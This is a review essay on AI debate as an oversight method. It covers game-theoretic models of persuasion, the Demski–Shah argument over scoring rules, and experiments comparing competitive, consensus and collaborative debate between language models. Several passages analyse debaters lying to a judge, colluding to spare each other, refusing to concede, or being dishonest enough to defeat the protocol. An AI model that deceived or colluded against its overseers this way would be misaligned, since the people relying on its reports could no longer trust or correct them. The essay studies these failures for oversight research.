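In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary under these conditions if the judge is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the advisers' preferences. A judge who doesn't know how many tests Alice ran can't tell how many results are missing. Competition is not generally enough for such a judge, but if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less prior knowledge and sophistication.

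Even a naive judge, who accepts whatever the advisers prove and never wonders what they left out, reaches the right decision as long as every possible mistake would hurt some adviser who can prove that it is a mistake. If the judge is heading for a mistake, that adviser prefers the decision that the full facts support and will produce those facts.

Advisers can disagree about a lot and still fail this test. Suppose an inspector must approve a bridge, order repairs or close it. The builder prefers approval to repairs and repairs to closure, and a rival firm has the reverse ranking. If the facts call for repairs, the rival will speak up when the inspector leans towards approval, and the builder will speak up when the inspector leans towards closure. Now suppose the rival would have to pay part of the repair bill. It still likes closure best but now prefers approval to repairs. If the inspector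 leans towards approval, neither firm will mention the defect, even though they still disagree about closure.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models advisers who start out knowing no more than the judge. Each chooses which test to run, at no cost, sees the result privately, and then sends the judge a message that can prove what the result was. The judge knows which tests they ran.

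Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the judge accepts it if that probability reaches 50%. Alice wants it accepted. If she alone chooses the test, she picks one that passes every correct answer and three out of every seven wrong ones. The answer passes 60% of the time, and an answer that passes is 50% likely to be correct, so the judge accepts it. The judge knows that the test is lenient but has no better evidence.

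Bob, who wants the answer rejected, could add a test that occasionally proves a correct answer correct and leaves the judge just under 50% sure that any other answer that passed Alice's test is correct. Alice would then want to add another test. Until the judge knows the truth, one of them will always want to provide more information.

The example relies on each adviser being able to add information alone but not remove what the others supply, so in equilibrium no adviser can prefer an outcome that tells the judge more. Gentzkow and Kamenica considered only equilibria in which advisers do not randomize. They found that the possible outcomes never become less informative, in the sense they define, when advisers stop colluding, more advisers join, or the advisers' preferences become less aligned. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if any group of the advisers is playing a zero-sum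 game and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's belief.

In a debate, if Alice's reward equals the probability that the judge gives to her answer, and Bob's reward is the rest, both payoffs are linear in the judge's belief. No test changes that belief on average, so neither debater can expect to gain by running one, and showing the judge nothing is an equilibrium. A win-or-lose verdict does give them a reason to investigate, so replacing it with a graded score to discourage gambling can also make them investigate less. This reasoning doesn't apply to debaters who already know the answer, because they can predict which way the evidence will move the judge.

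Advisers in the model can also test anything, including each other's claims. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) considers rivals who compete to be chosen by revealing information about the quality of their own proposals. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two senders also fell short of the full disclosure that the theory predicted. Together they still revealed more than a lone sender did, and the person they advised earned more. The first of the two used a noisy signal less often than the lone sender. The researchers explained the shortfall with a model in which players tend to pick better options but sometimes make mistakes.

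### Debaters who value truth but dislike changing their minds

These models have a judge who acts on what the advisers say. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, removed the judge and studied two debaters who want to be right themselves. Winning earns them nothing. Each debater's payoff is

*u* = *w* × *v* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end, *d* is the number of times the debater changed its mind about a proposition, and *w* is the weight on truth. With *w* = 2.5, a debater would accept two changes of mind to gain one true belief, but not three.

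In the main version, the debaters disagree about three propositions, each true or false, which gives eight possible positions. They start at random positions. At each step, chance decides who may offer an argument of the form "if the first is true and the second is true, then the third is true." That argument rules out the position in which the first two are true and the third is false. A debater whose position has been ruled out moves to the nearest one left. Arguments in the basic model can never rule out the truth, but they can lead a debater away from it. For example, if all three propositions are true, a debater who is wrong about only the first and has to move might land on the truth or on an equally near position with two errors.

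Each debater follows one of 17 fixed strategies. The *bold* ones always attack a position that one of the debaters holds, and a debater may attack its own. Under the *conservative* ones, one of the two debaters never has to move. The *compromising* ones combine both debaters' beliefs and may force a move. The *refuseniks* never force anyone to move, and the simplest of them, exit, ends the debate before it starts.

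Handfield and colleagues list the equilibria for four weights on truth, with an 80% chance of the debate continuing after each step. They leave out equilibria in which the debaters randomize.

| Weight on truth | Best for the two debaters together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | both compromise | both exit; or one exits and the other is conservative |
| 3.5 | one bold, one compromising | both exit; or one bold, one compromising |
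| 4.5 | one bold, one compromising | both exit; or one bold, one compromising |
| 9.5 | both bold | both exit; or both bold |

At a weight of 2.5, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain if both compromised, but each does better by arguing only for what it already believes. At 3.5, the compromising strategy in the equilibrium differs from the one best for the pair. In the middle of the table, one debater attacks positions while the other free-rides. The debaters' interests coincide only at the highest of the four weights. Even there, both exiting remains an equilibrium, because a debater gains nothing by being willing to argue with someone who has left.

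There are often several equilibria, so Handfield and colleagues imagine an "epistemic planner" who steers the debaters to the one that yields the most true beliefs. Their main accuracy results are therefore best cases. The debaters' own incentives don't steer them to that equilibrium, and when both exit, each is right only half the time on average. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoffs instead gave broadly similar results.

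Even with the planner's help, accuracy can fall as debaters care more about the truth. This happens in a band of fairly low weights on the truth, where the only equilibria involve randomizing, as in matching pennies. A debater will randomize only if its opponent keeps it indifferent between its options. The more the debater wants true beliefs, the more often the opponent has to use strategies that frustrate it. Sornwanee's advisers ignored a small interest in the truth, but in this model increasing such an interest can make both debaters worse informed.

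Mistakes make cooperation harder. When invalid arguments sometimes succeed, they can rule out the truth, and exit becomes the equilibrium over much of the range the researchers examined. The debaters' payoffs were positively correlated in every case the researchers could measure, so the model shows how partly aligned debaters can fail to cooperate, but it does not cover debaters with opposed interests. It is entirely theoretical and was not tested with human or AI debaters.

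### When the judge can check only some claims

Opposed payoffs alone cannot make a debate's verdict informative. In standard AI debate, the debaters care only about the verdict. Suppose a designer assigns Alice the answer yes and Bob the answer no, the judge can't check anything, and there is no penalty for lying. Alice and Bob can then make the same statements whether the true answer is yes or no, and the same statements persuade the judge. They are therefore playing the same zero-sum game in both cases. All equilibria of that game give Alice the same chance of winning, so she wins as often when she is wrong as when she is right.

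In the models of Crawford and Sobel, Krishna and Morgan, and Battaglini, advisers can inform the judge through cheap talk because what they want depends on the truth. Alice, for example, wants *θ* + 0.1, so her preferred action changes with *θ*. Those results could apply to AI systems that care about the consequences of the judge's decision, but they don't apply to debaters that want only to win.

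The results about proof carry over better. Suppose half of Alice's answers are wrong, and 40% of the wrong ones contain an error that the judge could confirm if Bob pointed it out. Bob wins by exposing those errors, and he has nothing to expose when Alice is right. If he shows no error, the chance that Alice is right rises from 50% to 62.5%, so the judge accepts her answer. With Bob, the judge is right 70% of the time instead of 50%.

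Bob needs only a little conflict of interest with Alice to do this job. Even if he puts a weight of 0.4 on Alice's win and 0.6 on his own, he speaks up unless the drawbacks of doing so outweigh a fifth of a win. One drawback is the risk of confusing the judge, which is a reason to want more conflict than the minimum.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's finding that competition never makes the outcome less informative is harder to apply to AI debate. Their judge understands every message, so one adviser can't obscure another's evidence. A judge who is swayed by length, like the one in Kenton et al.'s experiments, may learn less when a debater makes longer arguments.

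More opposed debaters would not help with the other 60% of wrong answers, because the judge can't confirm the errors in them. Catching those answers requires a judge who can check more, or debaters who find a false answer harder to defend than a true one.

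## Can honesty be an equilibrium under a non-zero-sum score?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (December 2020), Abram Demski argued against zero-sum payoffs. He proposed scoring debaters after every turn, with the loser of each exchange losing more than the winner gains. He wanted a debater with nothing true left to say to concede rather than keep arguing in the hope of a lucky verdict. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (not Nisarg Shah) replied in the comments that zero-sum payoffs already make honesty an equilibrium. By the end of their discussion, Demski had withdrawn most of his argument for the new score.

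### What Demski assumed about bad arguments

Demski started from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, who asked in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019) whether a world could violate our values in a way that nobody could explain to us. Armstrong doubted it because our values come from us, so it is hard to see how something could violate them if even a trustworthy AI could not tell us roughly which value was at stake. But he was very skeptical that we could get a trustworthy AI.

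Demski wanted to get the explanations from systems that nobody has reason to trust. Training one system to object to proposals won't work, because it will learn to make clever objections to almost anything, and the judge can't tell the real ones from the fake ones. So he extended Armstrong's conjecture from outcomes to arguments. Under the extended version, every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. If that explanation is also bad, it has an explanation of what is wrong with it, and so on.

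This is a stronger requirement than Armstrong's. As one commenter pointed out, the judge also has to see that the explanation applies to the argument in question. Another commenter worried that the explanation could be too long, since a misleading one-sentence argument can rest on a confusion that takes hours to clear up.

### The score

Alice opens with a proposal, and the debaters then take turns. The debate ends with some probability after each turn, or when nobody has anything to add. The judge evaluates only the newest contribution, assuming nobody will refute it. If it seems to refute the previous argument decisively, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0. Points accumulate, and later turns never cancel earlier scores.

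In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that might not allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work every day until the money runs out. The judge finds this convincing, which puts Alice at −2 and Bob at 1. Alice replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten if the person moved, and that the person's coworkers are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge sides with her, so she gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Both are now at −1, and Bob concedes.

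Alice's proposal survived, but she and Bob each finished a point down. Every refutation lowers the debaters' combined score by one point. It moves 1.5 points from one debater to the other and takes half a point from each, so their interests are mostly opposed but partly shared. Both would have scored higher if Bob had not raised his weak objection, and the score is designed to discourage such objections.

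### Why the penalty has to exceed the reward

Suppose Bob can make a false objection that convinces the judge, and Alice will refute it if she gets another turn. Let *p* be the probability that the debate ends after any given turn. Bob gains 1 immediately and loses 2 only if the debate continues, so the lie is worth

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, and Bob does better to concede for 0. If the penalty were 1, the lie would be worth

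1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*.

This is positive for any *p* above zero, because Bob might get the last word. The penalty must therefore exceed 1/(1 − *p*) times the reward. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, a penalty of 1.2 times the reward would be enough, and twice the reward leaves a comfortable margin.

Raising the stakes does not remove the incentive to lie under a zero-sum version of this score. If the winner of each exchange gains *L* and the loser loses *L*, the lie is worth *L* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *Lp*, which is positive however large *L* is. Demski acknowledged that some other zero-sum rule might solve the problem, but he didn't see one.

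The choice of penalty matters even more if Bob answers every refutation with another convincing lie and Alice refutes each one. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, Bob's average score is about half a point with a penalty of 1 and about −4.2 points with a penalty of 2.

Because the points accumulate, a debater caught lying faces the same choice as before and still does best to stop lying. With a single verdict at the end, a debater who expects to lose has no such reason to stop, since even a slim chance of winning is better than conceding.

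Suppose that both debaters refute false arguments, never make them, and concede when they have nothing true to add. If Alice opens with a true proposal, Bob concedes and she scores 0. If she opens with a false one, Bob refutes it and she loses 2 points, unless the debate ends first. Bob gains a point by refuting a false proposal, but attacking a true one is worth 2*p* − 1 to him, which is negative when *p* is below one half. Neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an honest equilibrium. It exists even if the judge would fall for some false replies to true arguments, because an honest opponent doesn't make them.

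### The score also protects liars

Those false replies create other equilibria, in which a false proposal stands. Suppose Alice opens with a false proposal and will answer any objection with something false but convincing. Bob could expose her and gain 1 point, but he would then lose 2 points unless the debate ended first. His expected score from objecting is 2*p* − 1, the same as if he were the liar, so he concedes and both score 0.

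More generally, let *q* be the probability that Alice has a convincing answer to Bob's objection and uses it. If Bob concedes after that, objecting is worth

1 − 2(1 − *p*)*q*,

whether or not his objection is true. With a 10% chance of the debate ending after each turn, he speaks up only if *q* is below about 56%. With a penalty of 1, he would always speak up. The larger penalty therefore deters Bob from exposing a lie as well as from telling one. When Shah raised this problem, Demski agreed that it was "really bad".

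Demski's essay also considers objections that may fail to convince the judge. By his rough estimate, exposing a lie benefits a debater only if the true objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as a false reply to it. Suppose Bob's true objection convinces the judge 80% of the time. If Alice's false reply would work 30% of the time, he expects to gain 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If it would work half the time, he expects to lose 0.2, so he says nothing. A general guarantee of honesty would require the least convincing true refutation to be twice as likely to succeed as the most convincing lie, which is a demanding condition.

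If the judge will believe a false reply to any statement, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either debater can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and both lose if both keep doing it. But the debaters take turns instead of moving simultaneously, and either can resign to stop the losses. A debater who doubts the opponent's honesty has good reason to resign early. The result resembles the equilibrium in which both debaters exit, which Handfield and colleagues call an "agreement to disagree".

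Kovařík's *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that shared rewards can lead debaters to spare each other criticism. Demski accepted this argument for play outside the honest equilibrium, where he called it "quite relevant" to his own game.

Early resignation also makes training hard to monitor. Debaters may concede immediately because they are honest and have nothing to object to, or because they are intimidated and objecting is dangerous. They score 0 either way, so neither the length of the debates nor the points show which equilibrium they have reached. Short debates also give them little practice at exposing false objections, and the honest equilibrium depends on that skill.

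The payoffs are more informative in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' zero-sum protocol. If Alice's average payoff stays below a known threshold, training has failed. If training succeeds, she gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5*ε*, where *ε* is a small error parameter. This guarantee assumes that her claims don't depend on a small set of evidence and that the debaters only make claims whose answers they know.

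### Can training reward honesty directly?

Demski thought his score might have an advantage if researchers learned to detect when a neural network is reasoning about how to mislead the judge. They could then penalize that reasoning in both debaters, because both ought to be honest. He argued that in standard debate one player has to find a plausible lie, so punishing lies could stop training from making progress. He called this advantage fragile, because Bob might still have to lie if the rules made him give his own answer before he could concede and Alice had already given an excellent one.

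His premise holds when the designer assigns one side a false answer, but the rules of Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same true answer. Shah pointed out that if the debaters answer simultaneously, both should be honest. Demski said he had missed this and had assumed that debaters would avoid giving the same answer, since neither could then win. A lie detector could therefore be useful in zero-sum debate too, and the designer could keep the game zero-sum by giving one debater's fine to the other.

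He also told a commenter who raised the standard worry about collusion that he hoped to train debaters to look only one step ahead, since the value of a statement depends on how the judge takes it and on the next reply. He argued that players rewarded in training only for short-term gains will defect in a prisoner's dilemma, though he added that a network might still develop its own goals during training and collude to achieve them. Even if that doesn't happen, defecting in this game means attacking whenever an attack raises the debater's score, which false attacks sometimes do.

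### Shah's proof for the zero-sum game

Shah didn't see why the score had to be non-zero-sum. His proof relies on an assumption he called weak factored cognition. Under this assumption, any question with a correct answer has a finite tree of subquestions that supports that answer. The judge can check the answers at the tips of the tree, and can check every other answer given the answers directly below it. The judge also never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

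Suppose the debaters take turns and the debate can go on as long as necessary. Alice states the correct answer and the subanswers that support it. Bob must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers, which Alice then defends in the same way. Each dispute moves one level down a finite tree of subanswers, so they eventually reach a claim that the judge can check, and Alice wins. She can't do better than always winning, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for her.

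If the debaters answer simultaneously, the same reasoning gives an honest debater at least an even chance of winning against any opponent. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so neither debater can guarantee more than an even chance, and honesty is therefore an equilibrium strategy for both. This last step depends on the debaters' payoffs being opposed, because in other games a strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff need not be part of an equilibrium.

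Demski accepted the proof only if Bob has to attack Alice's claims and can't build a case of his own instead. In Demski's example, Alice says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks the sum into three easy steps. Bob says it is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, he says he doesn't know, but that her argument may contain an error deep in a huge tree. If the debate follows Bob's argument, he can defend 2 + 3 = 6 the same way, and so on forever. Shah preferred rules that make each debater rebut the other's claims. In case a dishonest debater could still steer the debate toward its own argument, he suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would take only twice as much work.

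When debates have a fixed length limit, the proof also needs every correct answer to have a tree no deeper than that limit, which Shah conceded is presumably false. The debaters must be able to find the tree too, and the obfuscated arguments problem shows that a debater with limited computing power may fail to.

Some true answers have no supporting tree. Demski's example was what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish but no surviving evidence shows this, no debate will establish it, however long it runs. Shah replied that the honest answer in that case is that nobody can tell, because a good AI system should report what it has reason to believe.

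### Does the new score lose computational power?

Shah also worried that Demski's game might not reach PSPACE, which standard debate does in theory. Demski claimed only that his version could handle problems in NP, whose solutions a judge can check directly.

This limit comes from how he modeled the judge and has little to do with the 2-point penalty. In the PSPACE result, the judge accepts a claim about an enormous computation as long as the opponent doesn't challenge it. Demski thought this unreasonable early in training, when unchallenged claims may well be false. His judge weighs each claim on its merits but can make silly mistakes, such as approving any travel route that the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. The opponent then points out such mistakes, so the extra turns make the judge more reliable without extending the range of problems debate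 can solve.

Demski suggested recovering the lost power in stages. Designers would train debaters with an unaided judge until their statements could survive an immediate objection. They would then freeze those debaters, let the judge consult them on smaller questions, train new debaters against the stronger judge, and repeat. Each stage would depend on the previous one reaching an honest equilibrium, and he didn't claim to have a training method that reaches one.

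### What Demski conceded

Demski wanted the new score mainly because a losing debater in a zero-sum game never has to stop arguing. If a convincing reply always exists, whoever speaks last wins, so a loser who keeps arguing has an even chance, while one who concedes has none. Even when dishonesty gains nothing on average, a debater loses nothing by lying only when the alternative is to concede, so training gives it no incentive to stop. Shah replied that a debater who keeps arguing doesn't necessarily win. In a debate with turns, Bob's lying would not stop Alice from answering honestly, and designers could use her answers.

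Demski changed his mind because of the case where every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply. The debaters then can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones by how well they do in the game. For any honest strategy there should be a dishonest one that does equally well, so no score based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. If instead some true arguments have no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to reach them, an honest debater wins under the ordinary zero-sum score, so the new score isn't needed to single out honesty.

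Demski would have preferred a weaker assumption, that convincing false replies always exist but are harder to find during training. But if lies are hard to find, a dishonest debater can't keep producing them, and Demski's penalty is again unnecessary. In a note added to the essay, he conceded that he had not given much of an argument for preferring a non-zero-sum score. He wrote in the comments that such a score would help only under "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall."

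Demski did not retract his derivation that honest play is an equilibrium under his score if a true refutation always answers a lie and the debate is likely to continue. He still thought that losing debaters who refuse to concede could be a problem, though probably not one his score could fix. The critic in Kenton's experiments ended up refusing to concede when it was losing. Shah also conceded that weak factored cognition did not follow from Demski's assumption about bad arguments, though he had earlier claimed that it did.

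The discussion left Demski less confident in debate of any kind. He had not realized how much an honest equilibrium depends on convincing false replies not existing, rather than just being hard to find. He could imagine debaters settling into honesty during training because a first clumsy lie would always fail, even if a skilled liar could succeed. But he thought it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions this depends on.

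Later theory has set a higher standard than Demski's score can meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that both debaters be honest in the game's global equilibrium, where neither could earn more by giving a dishonest answer. It also requires that debaters with realistic computing power be able to reach that equilibrium in training. The protocol of Li and colleagues goes further by making honesty the best policy on each question, not just on average. It restricts what the debaters may say, requiring Bob to identify a flawed part of Alice's claim. Demski had asked for the same restriction before he would accept Shah's proof.

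## Do collaborative debates beat adversarial ones in experiments?

Two recent studies found that AI debaters help a judge more when prompted to look for the truth together than when prompted to win. Neither study trained or rewarded its debaters, so the results show how existing models behave when asked to cooperate, which may differ from what models would learn to do if they shared a reward.

### Looking for errors together

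In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of language models whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. The responses came from RealMistake, a benchmark with 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing math word problems that meet certain requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contained errors.

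Different models tend to make different mistakes, so pairing them could help. A judge who always sided with whichever model was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Chen and colleagues compared three formats and assumed a payoff for each.

- In competitive debate, one model argues that the response contains an error and the other argues that it does not. Each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its answer.
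- In consensus-seeking debate, the models read each other's answers and revise their own. Both earn the probability that their answers match.
- In collaborative debate, each model earns the amount of information that its messages add about the true answer, beyond what the judge already has.

Despite its name, the collaborative format still assigns the two models opposite answers, as ordinary debate does. Its prompt also asks each model to propose tests that would settle the question, run those tests against both sides, adopt the opponent's valid points, admit a possible flaw in its own case and state its confidence. Software checks whether the debaters' quotations match the source. The models debate only if their initial answers differ, whereas the competitive format holds a debate about every response, which often makes a model defend an answer that neither model believes.

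The main measure was the F2 score, which combines recall (*R*), the share of real errors that the judge finds, with precision (*P*), the share of its error reports that are correct. The formula, F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), gives recall much more weight. The table shows the average over the three tasks. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
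|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Collaborative debate scored higher than competitive and consensus-seeking debate for every pair. When Chen and colleagues repeated four of the pairings ten times, it beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, while consensus-seeking debaters often repeated each other.

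Some of the gap comes from collaborative debate's rule of skipping the debate when the models already agree. When Chen and colleagues added this rule to competitive debate, its scores improved but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair of models. Competitive debate was also more sensitive to the choice of judge. Between GPT-4o mini and Llama, it scored 56.4 with GPT-4o mini as judge and 80.2 with Llama as judge, while the collaborative score barely changed.

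The benefit also depended on using two different models. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o mini, collaborative debate scored 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 that a single copy scored alone. This is a problem for combining collaboration with self-play.

### What the F2 score rewards

A checker that called every response faulty would find every error and have an F2 score of about 89, higher than any score in the table. A high F2 score may therefore mean only that the judge tends to call responses faulty.

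The F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, helps to show whether this happened. Together, the published F1 and F2 scores determine how many errors each judge found. For the 140 math problems and the first pair in the table, they imply these counts:

| | Faulty problems caught (of 87) | Good problems rejected (of 53) | Correct verdicts (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 85 | 44 | 94 |
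| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 86 | 44 | 95 |
| Competitive | 56 | 28 | 81 |
| Consensus | 86 | 48 | 91 |
| Collaborative | 87 | 48 | 92 |
| Rejecting everything | 87 | 53 | 87 |

Collaborative debate caught every faulty problem, but it also rejected nearly all the good ones and gave fewer correct verdicts than either model alone. It did better on the questions about answerability, where the same method gives 89 correct verdicts for collaborative debate, 82 for each model alone and 73 for competitive debate.

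Competitive debate therefore did badly by either measure, and the case against Chen and colleagues' version of it is solid. The claim that collaborative debate improves on a single model is weaker, because it depends on the task and on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. A supervisor who fears missed errors could reasonably prefer F2, but would also have to accept a checker that rejects 48 of 53 good problems.

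Judges in competitive debates had the opposite bias. When GPT-4o mini debated DeepSeek-R1 and judged the result, it rejected only 34 of the 140 math problems and missed 57 of the 87 faulty ones. The debater defending GPT-4's work usually won, even when the work was faulty.

### A theorem that compares best cases with worst cases

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem that ranks the formats by how often the judge is wrong:

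collaborative ≤ consensus-seeking ≤ competitive.

In one model, the judge chooses a rule for interpreting the debate, and the debaters then play a Nash equilibrium. Competitive debate there leaves the judge no better off than without a debate, because it has a babbling equilibrium.

Each game can have several equilibria. Chen and colleagues score competitive debate by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, but score the other two formats by the equilibrium that is best for the judge. This biases the comparison against competitive debate.

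Collaborative debate can lose its advantage over competitive debate when each is judged by its worst equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each earns more for a more informative message. Each earns the maximum if both always tell the truth, but also if both always state the opposite, because anyone who knew their habit could reverse what they said to recover the answer. Both patterns are equilibria, and a judge who believes the debaters is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. The judge has to choose a rule without knowing which equilibrium they will play, so the best worst-case rule is to ignore them, and collaborative debate then guarantees no more than competitive debate does.

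If the two formats are compared by their best equilibria, collaborative debate beats competitive debate when the judge can check nothing. Competitive debate is then cheap talk, and debaters win as often with false answers as with true ones. But when the judge can confirm some errors, babbling (making statements that carry no information) is not an equilibrium, because a debater gains by pointing those errors out. The theorem's claim that competitive debate adds nothing therefore holds only if the judge can't verify what the debaters say.

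The comparison between collaboration and consensus has a different weakness. The proof assumes that both kinds of debater would produce the same messages, and that the consensus format then discards the ones they disagree about. But debaters with different payoffs would probably produce different messages.

The collaborative payoff is also hard to use, because measuring it requires knowing the true answer, at least on the training questions. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters on this payoff in future work, but in their experiments they only wrote prompts they hoped would have a similar effect.

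Kenton and colleagues came close to testing such a payoff in a side experiment. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with an answer key, rewarding him when he convinced the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favored. Bob improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do so accurately, so his difficulty was evidently in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. Rewarding debaters for arguing for the truth may therefore do little good if the judge can't recognize it.

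### Letting the experts settle it themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let debaters change their answers. Their protocol borrows from human mediation, where a third party helps people resolve a dispute instead of ruling on it.

1. Two strong models, the experts, answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasoning.
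2. Each expert reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and says whose argument is stronger on each.
3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The experts repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, or until they have done so five times.
5. A weaker model, the judge, reads their final answers and reasoning and learns whether they agree. It then chooses an answer, and it may overrule an agreement.

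The hope is that the experts will find the crux, the specific point that decides their disagreement. For example, one question asked which intermediate result helps to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. GPT-4o chose 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether GPT-4o can reach 24 with all four numbers. Its best attempt was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. Ordinary debate can also expose the crux. The judge got this question right after Claude pointed out the missing number.

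Jiang and colleagues tested pairs of expert models on 620 questions from three difficult benchmarks, keeping only questions on which the two experts disagreed and one was right. The experts were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 for 367 questions, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking for the other 253. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, a small model. In the debates, each expert had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In another format, the judge read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's work. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

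| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. But debate was a weak baseline, because its judges were right slightly less often than chance. On every question, one of the two experts was right, so choosing between their answers at random would have been right 50% of the time.

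The better expert alone was more accurate overall than any of the protocols. A supervisor could have used a small test set to learn which expert was usually better, then followed only that one. GLM and Kimi were the only pair that gained accuracy by talking, and they beat Kimi alone by less than three points. GPT-4o and Claude were less accurate together than Claude alone.

### The experts decide, and the judge agrees

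The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every benchmark. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, it accepted 605 of their 607 agreements. Disagreement resolution therefore mostly measures how often the stronger of two conflicting arguments persuades an expert, and the weak judge has almost no influence on the result.

The experts were not very good at recognizing the stronger argument. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers, which gives these rates of switching:

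| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o almost always gave way, whether it was right or wrong, so the pair's final answer depended mostly on Claude. Only Kimi was much more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones, which helps explain why its pair did best. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at this.

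Jiang and colleagues credit the successes to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They counted high confidence as a probability of 0.75 and measured the squared error. A model that always claimed high confidence would have an error of 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. GLM's errors were about 0.07 and 0.54, so it seems to have been confident nearly all the time, which gave the other expert very little information.

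Their theorem about weak judges has a related problem. According to the theorem, disagreement resolution beats debate if the experts are well enough calibrated. This relies on a guarantee that both experts end up right with probability at least 1 − 8*β*, where *β* is the squared error of their confidence. The highest confidence counts as 0.75 in these experiments, so *β* is at least 0.0625 and the guaranteed probability is at most 50%, which a coin toss between the two answers would also achieve.

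A further experiment provides better evidence for the method. Jiang and colleagues discarded some questions so that each expert in a pair was right about half the time, which removed the benefit of following the better one. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. On average, it was right about 59% of the time, and debate about 42%. So when the experts were evenly matched, talking to each other led them to the truth somewhat more often than chance would have. But GPT-4o and Claude reached the right answer only about a third of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest benchmark.

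Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage over debate when the judges were better. In a test with GPT-4o and Claude as the experts and three judges, including the stronger GPT-4, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from watching the experts argue. A weak judge may do better to leave the argument to the experts, if the experts want to get it right.

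### Fallible models and deceptive ones

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They concede that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat their protocol, but say that debate is "similarly vulnerable." They also warn of "agreement traps," in which both experts settle on a wrong answer.

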